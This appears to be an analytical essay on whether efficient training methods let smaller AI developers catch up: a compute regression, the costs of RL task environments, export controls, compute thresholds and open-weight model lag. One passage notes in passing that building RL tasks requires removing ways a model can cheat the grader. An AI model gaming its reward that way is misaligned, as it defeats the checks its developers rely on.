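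Large's lead shrinks only in the last row. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth little. After another tenfold saving, Small would have 60 points and Large would still have only 65 useful points. The levelling argument is therefore strongest for tasks where a model can be good enough. It is weak where the value comes from beating an opponent, as in automated trading or a lawsuit, because even a tiny lead can decide who wins.

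Pilz and colleagues offer a conceptual model and do not fit it to data. In its basic form, developers can use only the models they train themselves. If Large released its parameters, Small could download a 70-point model instead of training one.

### A regression on 809 models

Three researchers at MIT tried to measure how much of the difference between models comes from compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, the researchers collected an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

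ln[y / (1 − y)] = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for random guessing. The left side, called the log-odds, is zero at 50 percent.
- C is training compute in FLOP.
- β₀ is a constant, and β shows how much more compute helps.
- δ is the same for all models from the same period and captures progress that everybody shares.
- ν is the same for all models from one developer. This is the "secret sauce".
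- ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would take a model from 50 to 69 percent. Dividing any of the other effects by β gives the equivalent compute saving as a power of ten. Microsoft's ν is 1.41, and 1.41/0.79 is 1.78, so a small developer would need 10^1.78, or about 60, times as much compute to match Microsoft's results.

By this measure, shared progress brought a 7.5-fold gain between the first and last periods. The most efficient developer, NVIDIA, had a 61-fold advantage over small developers. After adjusting for release period, the researchers also found a 41-fold gap between models from the same developer at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11-fold and the gap between models from the same developer was 186-fold.

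These factors are small compared with the growth in compute. GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best of the first period. The table divides the rise in score between these two models among its causes, and does the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 percent.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B → GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 → Minitron 4B |
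|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Score | 30.2% → 84.6% | 16.6% → 18.0% |

Extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement at the frontier. The researchers also broke down each best model's score separately. They attributed 77 percent of the first model's score and 88 percent of the last model's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90 percent. At lower levels of performance, the improvement came from efficiency. The compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Both results fit the distinction between performance and access.

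### How firm the 80 to 90 percent is

The regression covers almost none of the period in which reasoning models have been on sale. Its data end two months after R1 came out, and the researchers excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for how much compute these models use to answer. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

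They also calculated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, and in most cases counted only pre-training tokens. Suppose two developers each pre-train with 10²⁵ FLOP and one of them then spends another 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The regression would attribute that developer's higher score to its secret sauce, although the developer had used twice as much compute. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), major gains now come from increasing reinforcement learning compute. Applying the same method to current models would therefore make scale look less important than it is.

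Help from a teacher model also counts as the developer's own efficiency. Minitron 4B, the last of the small models above, used 10^21.4 FLOP, enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens. NVIDIA could train it so briefly because it had cut Minitron down from one of its larger models and then used that model as the teacher. Microsoft, whose estimated advantage is almost as large as NVIDIA's, trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. Some of the 61-fold advantage therefore comes from compute used on other models.

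The ranking of developers is also unstable. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are so uncertain that none differs significantly from the figure for small developers. In the full sample, NVIDIA is estimated to be about nine times as efficient as Alibaba's Qwen team, but in a separate regression on the smaller models of major developers, Qwen is about 20 times as efficient as NVIDIA.

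The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute is an outsider's estimate. If models with such estimates are excluded, the best model of the last period is DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers list at 10^25.8 FLOP. They seem to have counted all of V3's parameters, since 6 × 671 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens gives that figure. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth of the listed figure. With β unchanged, the correction would reduce compute's contribution to the rise between Llama 2 and V3 from 1.5 to about 0.5, out of a total of 1.8. It would also raise DeepSeek's estimated efficiency advantage above the 2.3-fold figure from the regression.

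The leading models did use far more compute than their predecessors. But the regression wrongly counts the saving from sparse routing as extra compute and the effect of reinforcement learning as better technique. The first error overstates the role of compute and the second understates it, so the 80 to 90 percent figure is a poor guide to how much compute matters for sparse reasoning models.

### The compute needed to invent a method

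If only developers with a lot of compute can produce efficient methods, those developers can decide whether anyone else learns of them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training methods found in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. The last column below converts his estimates at the rate DeepSeek achieved when training V3.

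| Method | Inventor | FLOP | H800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Google | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 33 |
| Load balancing by bias (2024) | DeepSeek | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 2,200 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ | 85,000 |
| Fine-grained experts (2024) | DeepSeek | 1.2 × 10²³ | 97,000 |
| Predicting several tokens at once (2024) | Meta | 3.9 × 10²³ | 313,000 |

The Transformer, the most important method on the list, needed the least compute of these five. Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible amount, mostly because they perform the same calculation faster, so the inventors could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still required many chips. Barnett estimates that one method for spreading training across a cluster used hardware capable of 479,000 trillion operations per second, equivalent to roughly 480 Nvidia H100s.

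Barnett then asked which methods a limit on compute would have blocked. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s, which fit in a single server. He thinks these figures overstate the effect, because researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute or run their chips for longer. He concludes that caps on their own are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

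However, new methods are becoming more expensive to develop. Excluding methods that took negligible compute, the FLOP used to develop each method grew 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continued to 2028, developing a typical method would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

A developer can take many of its methods from others, as DeepSeek did for V3. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for the model, and even this share may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. The other 12 came from Google, Meta, several universities and other sources. By Barnett's estimates, DeepSeek's experiments for its own five methods took 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of what it used to pre-train V3. At $2 per GPU-hour, those experiments would cost about $0.9 million.

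The true figure was higher, because Barnett could count only the experiments that papers report, and papers seldom report failed ones. He also left out closed laboratories and everything after pre-training. Khatri and colleagues' work suggests that large-scale research on reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly to compare and combine existing methods.

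### Training tasks with a price

A paper on reinforcement learning can describe the reward, the update rule and every setting without providing the problems used to train the model. Mathematics problems are easy to find, but for office work and software development, somebody has to build an environment, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, and then write tasks for it, each with an instruction and a way to grade the result.

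Barber and Denain asked 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers about this market for an Epoch AI newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. One interviewee put a good copy of a product like the messaging program Slack at around $300,000. A laboratory pays four to five times the usual price for exclusive use of a task or environment. Some laboratories build their own, partly to hide their training goals from suppliers.

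Efficient training methods don't make these tasks cheaper. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of compute per task. If the task itself costs $2,000, the total is $4,400. A method that cuts the compute tenfold lowers that total only by about half, to $2,240.

For a small developer, the tasks can cost more than the training. RadixArk trained DaisyRose on 1,200 tasks, and the run would cost $126,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Buying that many tasks at the usual prices would cost between $240,000 and $2.4 million. For the largest laboratories, compute costs more than tasks. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while forecasts put OpenAI's research and development compute for 2026 at about $19 billion.

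Money alone isn't enough to get good tasks, because removing the ways a model can cheat the grader takes many rounds of testing. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. This skill stays with the organisation that built it up. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed over 150 studies and reports on reasoning data and found that the data often determine whether post-training succeeds.

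### What Marin had to build for itself

Marin, the open project behind Snowball, ran into this shortage. Feuer writes that there is very little high-quality public data for reinforcement learning, and that open-source training software is immature compared with what frontier laboratories use. Other new laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams to build private software. Marin adapted open tools instead, and it publishes its data, code and experiments.

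The Marin team trained over 100 versions of Snowball after pre-training. The released version descends from a chain of only 14 models, and most of the others contributed only information about what to avoid. Even in the successful chain, most versions did worse than their predecessors on some benchmarks. A company's paper usually describes only the recipe that worked, so readers have to repeat many of the failures.

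In Marin's own tests, Snowball scored about the same as gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. When Marin adjusted the scores for training compute, Snowball ranked first among comparable models, though its lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant. This suggests that a lack of compute held Snowball back at least as much as a lack of private data, but Feuer warns that the science behind such adjustments is immature.

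Some companies are trying to make the missing pieces public. The start-up Prime Intellect complains that large laboratories are turning environments into private property, according to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*, and runs a public hub as an alternative. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) describes a shared tool for building environments, which a committee from NVIDIA, Reflection, Mercor and other companies now coordinates. A shared tool reduces the engineering work, but developers still need tasks to put in it, and Mercor makes its money by selling those tasks.

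### Recipes that need many teams

Current recipes also require a large organisation. Lambert blamed much of Olmo 3's delay on the Allen Institute's small size, and says on Interconnects that anyone following a complicated recipe is "wrangling an org chart". He attributes the difference between fully open and industrial recipes to the same cause, although papers never make this explicit. Timbers adds that the Allen Institute could not afford to buy large amounts of data and had to rely on research instead.

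Even a complete description is hard to apply. Companies and nonprofits ask Lambert for advice on their recipes, and he tells them he would need to spend 20 hours a week on the details before he could help. A team with a working recipe can improve it one part at a time, but another team would find the whole recipe hard to rebuild from scratch.

These advantages are real, but the skills they produce can spread to other developers. A model trained on private tasks shows the skills it learned in its answers. If its developer releases the parameters, others can fine-tune their own models on those answers without seeing the tasks, as NVIDIA did with solutions written by DeepSeek's models. Private tasks and large organisations therefore protect a lead in new skills more than they prevent others from acquiring old ones.

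### Export controls

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips in November 2026. It already required licences to send advanced chips to China, and to Chinese companies anywhere. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other countries, and that the new rule aims to limit the use of these rented chips for training. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The same rule formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which officials never enforced.

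The limit corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips in linked data centres are counted together. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s, which are about as fast as H100s at arithmetic, so a run of that size would be under the limit. Pre-training V3 took 2,048 chips, which would exceed the limit, but a company could repeat that run within it by using 750 chips for about five months.

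People who believe that efficient methods narrow the gap between developers expect such controls to weaken every year, because the permitted chips can train better and better models. The access effect supports this view. The performance effect is a reason to keep the controls, since developers with more chips gain from the same methods and stay ahead. Neither view implies that controls can stop a country from inventing methods. Half the methods in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, about 1 percent of the new limit, and he concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. The controls also don't restrict training tasks or the answers of open-weight models.

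### Rules triggered by training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Trinity Large, both well below either threshold.

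A fixed compute threshold covers a given capability for only a limited time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ two years later, and the EU's presumption would no longer cover it. Lowering the threshold to match would bring in more developers every year, many of them small.

Pilz and colleagues' model suggests a more modest purpose for a compute threshold. If the largest runs produce new dangerous capabilities first, regulators can use a threshold to find them early, and governments can prepare defences before smaller developers catch up. They therefore expect oversight of the biggest spenders to address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Distillation can shorten that time. A regulator that counted only Minitron's own 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP would have missed nearly all the compute behind Minitron's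 abilities.

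## How far other developers' models trail the leaders

Capability lag is the time one group of models takes to match a score another group has reached. Most published estimates compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This only roughly compares large developers with small ones, since Amazon, a large developer, has released one of the strongest open-weight models.

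### From 64 days to 93

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open-weight model's parameters became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines its tests into one estimate of general capability.

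Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on this index. Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November 2026. The first closed model at that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag, still counted from 1 September, had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

Between releases, the lag grows by one day every day. It falls only when a new open-weight model matches a more recent closed one. If the next such model arrives 90 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro and is again 64 days behind, the lag would reach 154 days just before its release and average 109 days over the 90 days. Someone could correctly report the lag as 64, 109 or 154 days, so a lag measured on release day shouldn't be compared with an average over all days.

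On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. A new record by a closed model immediately widens the gap in points but does not change the lag, which depends only on when a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337. The 93-day lag also does not mean that Moonshot needs another 93 days to reach 368.

Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days in December 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb made an earlier calculation of the same kind for 23 open-weight models that each set a new record for the group, and found lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months.

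### Estimates by measure and date

Epoch AI compares the best open-weight and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and averages the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It also has a cybersecurity index, and its *Open-weight models* reports the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own security tests on two Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to data on the length of tasks models can complete. Feuer gives an estimate for Marin's open model Snowball.

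| Estimate | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | Best open-weight and best closed model, daily average | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models | Models up to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, task length | Trends for open-weight and closed models | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 with the best closed models | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
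| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the first closed model at its level | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Feuer, general | Snowball with open-weight models of similar size | October 2026 | 9–15 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag depends on a generous rule for when an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates its index many times on resampled data. It counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

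Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. K2.6 had not yet caught up by the strict rule, but the two models can count as level under the generous rule because each score has a margin of error about ten points wide.

The estimates also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is slightly longer than the three-month average it found for January 2023 to October 2025. AISI found that the lag had shrunk in cybersecurity, where open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025.

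In AISI's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model that was almost seven months older. AISI has few such simulations, so it treats this result as weaker evidence. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so its results may slightly understate their abilities.

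A lag measured in June 2026 can't show how long other developers will take to match advances made just before then. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps. In Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which draws on about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's result, because the leaders had moved well ahead in four months.

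Mozilla's trends are the least suitable for forecasting. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. But followers often improve by copying leaders, so there is little reason to expect them to keep improving faster once they catch up. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

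All the estimates except Feuer's concern the best open-weight models, which few people can run on their own hardware. Kimi K3's parameters occupy 1.56 terabytes, and running it with one widely used serving program requires at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips. In Mozilla's data, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. An organisation with one server is therefore more than four months behind in practice.

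Snowball's lag of 9 to 15 months can't be added to the other figures, because Feuer compares Snowball with open-weight models of its size, not closed ones. The upper end fits Snowball's closest match, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out almost 15 months earlier. Marin could read the same papers as those models' developers, so its lag probably comes from the shortages of compute and data described earlier.

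These figures exclude unreleased models. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for two months before September, Kimi's true lag in November would have been about four months instead of two.

### A gap of 3 points becomes 12

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores that it revises as models improve. It released version 5 on 28 October 2026. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that 60 percent of the weight now goes to private questions or hidden answers, and that the gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12.

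Artificial Analysis's methodology page lists nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the largest test of knowledge work, a model receives the files of a simulated business project, with thousands of documents, and must produce finished reports. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already given private tests more weight in September, in version 4.2, "to prevent gaming".

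The gap changed during the year as new models and new versions of the index were released. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the July and September scores from Tom's Hardware, and the October figures from IT之家.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Leading closed model | Leading open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | before 4.2 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | 6 |
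| 17 July | before 4.2 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |
| October | 4.3 | – | – | 3 |
| 28 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |

The last row counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot did not release its parameters until a week later. The highest score IT之家 reports for a model that people could already download is 32, which would make the gap 26 points. The true gap may be smaller, because the firm had not yet rescored many older models. On 2 November, Raschka (2026) found version 5 totals for only 15 of the 87 models he could match to the firm's pages.

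The wider gap may be only partly due to developers of open-weight models tuning them to public tests, which would make the models do worse when the questions are hidden. Epoch AI says that open-weight models do tend to perform worse on private benchmarks, and considers such tuning a plausible reason. But one of the widest differences is on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions that the firm's methodology marks as public. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68 percent on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37. The test carries 10 percent of the weight, so it contributes 0.10 × 31, or about 3 of the 12 points.

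The results on FrontierCode 2.0 also fit the explanation badly. This benchmark tests whether the maintainers of real open-source projects would accept a model's changes to their code. The company Cognition released it on the same day as version 5 of the index, so developers had no time to tune their models to version 2.0 of the benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still scored 28 percent, while Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7 percent.

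The gap could also be wider on harder tasks, because good models all score near the top of an easy test. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) allows a rough check, since it reports results on two versions of the command-line test Terminal-Bench. On version 2.1, Kimi K3 scores 88.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 91.4 percent. On the much harder version 4, they score 21.5 and 55.8 percent.

The S-shaped formula that Ho and colleagues used to put benchmarks on one scale can estimate how much of the wider gap on version 4 comes from difficulty. On version 2.1, Fable led Kimi K3 by 2.36 − 2.02 = 0.34 in log-odds, and the gap would be the same on version 4 if only the difficulty had changed. Fable scored 55.8 percent on version 4, or 0.23 in log-odds, so Kimi K3 should have scored 0.23 − 0.34 = −0.11, or 47 percent. It scored less than half of that. The new version may separate models more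 sharply or need skills that Kimi K3 lacked, or Kimi's developers may have tuned it to the old version. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 67 percent in Artificial Analysis's own run of version 4, the highest of any model. The two runs may have used different settings, but a lead on one benchmark can evidently disappear within months.

The gap also depends on the mix of subjects tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on Terminal-Bench but is far behind on HLE-Diamond. Moving another 10 percent of the weight to HLE-Diamond from a test on which it ties with Opus 5.5 would widen the gap by 3 points.

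Artificial Analysis changed the secrecy, difficulty and mix of its tests at the same time, so the total scores don't show how much each change affected the gap. Separating the effects would require results for the same models on public and hidden questions of equal difficulty in the same subject. Until somebody publishes such results, the gap's rise from 3 points to 12 is good evidence that the older versions made the two groups look closer than they are on demanding work, but not that open-weight models fell behind in October. One week after the revision, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on the Progress Index was only 64 days.

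### Catching up without the leader's methods

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, interpret the lag as the time methods take to spread. They divide the history of language models into three eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading laboratory makes an advance, and others work out what it did and copy it. The time open-weight models needed to match the era's first closed model has halved with each new era.

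That trend covers only three eras, so it consists of just two steps. Cloutier and colleagues also chose each era's benchmarks partly by personal taste, and they measure the gap to the era's first closed model, which its developer has usually surpassed by the time others match it. Even if the trend is right, benchmark scores measure what a model can do, not how its developer achieved it. A developer can catch up in at least three ways without learning the leader's methods.

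A developer can start from another developer's parameters. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, built SWE-2 by applying more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3. This raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 from 44.2 to 50.0 percent, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out nine days earlier. Cognition seems to have almost no lag on this test, but most of the score was already there in Kimi K3, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning on programming. On Terminal-Bench 4, where Kimi K3 was weak, the same training brought SWE-2 to only 27.3 percent, about half of Fable's score.

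Cognition didn't need Moonshot's training method either. Moonshot had trained a separate specialist for each combination of subject and reasoning effort, then merged them by multi-teacher distillation. Cognition trained all effort levels in a single run, with the reward

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ is a penalty that differs between effort levels. A high λ trains the model to keep C low, and a low λ lets it work for longer. Cognition got Moonshot's capability through the released parameters and kept its own training recipe.

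Some of Kimi K3's progress may have come from its larger size instead of better methods. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for every model from Kimi K2 to K2.6. Moonshot also raised its price for a million output tokens from $4 to $15, which suggests that each token takes more computation, though the price could have risen for other reasons.

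Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, although it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Size can't explain this result, so Moonshot must have gained something from better methods, better data or other developers' models. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

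The most disputed route is distillation from a competitor's closed model. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI claimed in a joint advisory that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Claude Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's study calls the claim "asserted, and unshown".

The dates limit how much such training could have contributed to Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Artificial Analysis had a score for K3 by 17 July, 38 days later. That is enough time to fine-tune a model on another model's answers but hardly enough to pre-train one with 2.8 trillion parameters. If the claim is true, the training could explain some of K3's skill at particular tasks, but Moonshot would still have had to build the base model by other means.

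DeepSeek faced a similar accusation over R1. In January 2025, media reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the peer reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its pre-training text contained AI-generated answers.

DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't verify the denial directly. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure of it. He thought other laboratories' attempts at DeepSeek's recipe were better evidence, and their results suggested that it works well enough without OpenAI's examples.
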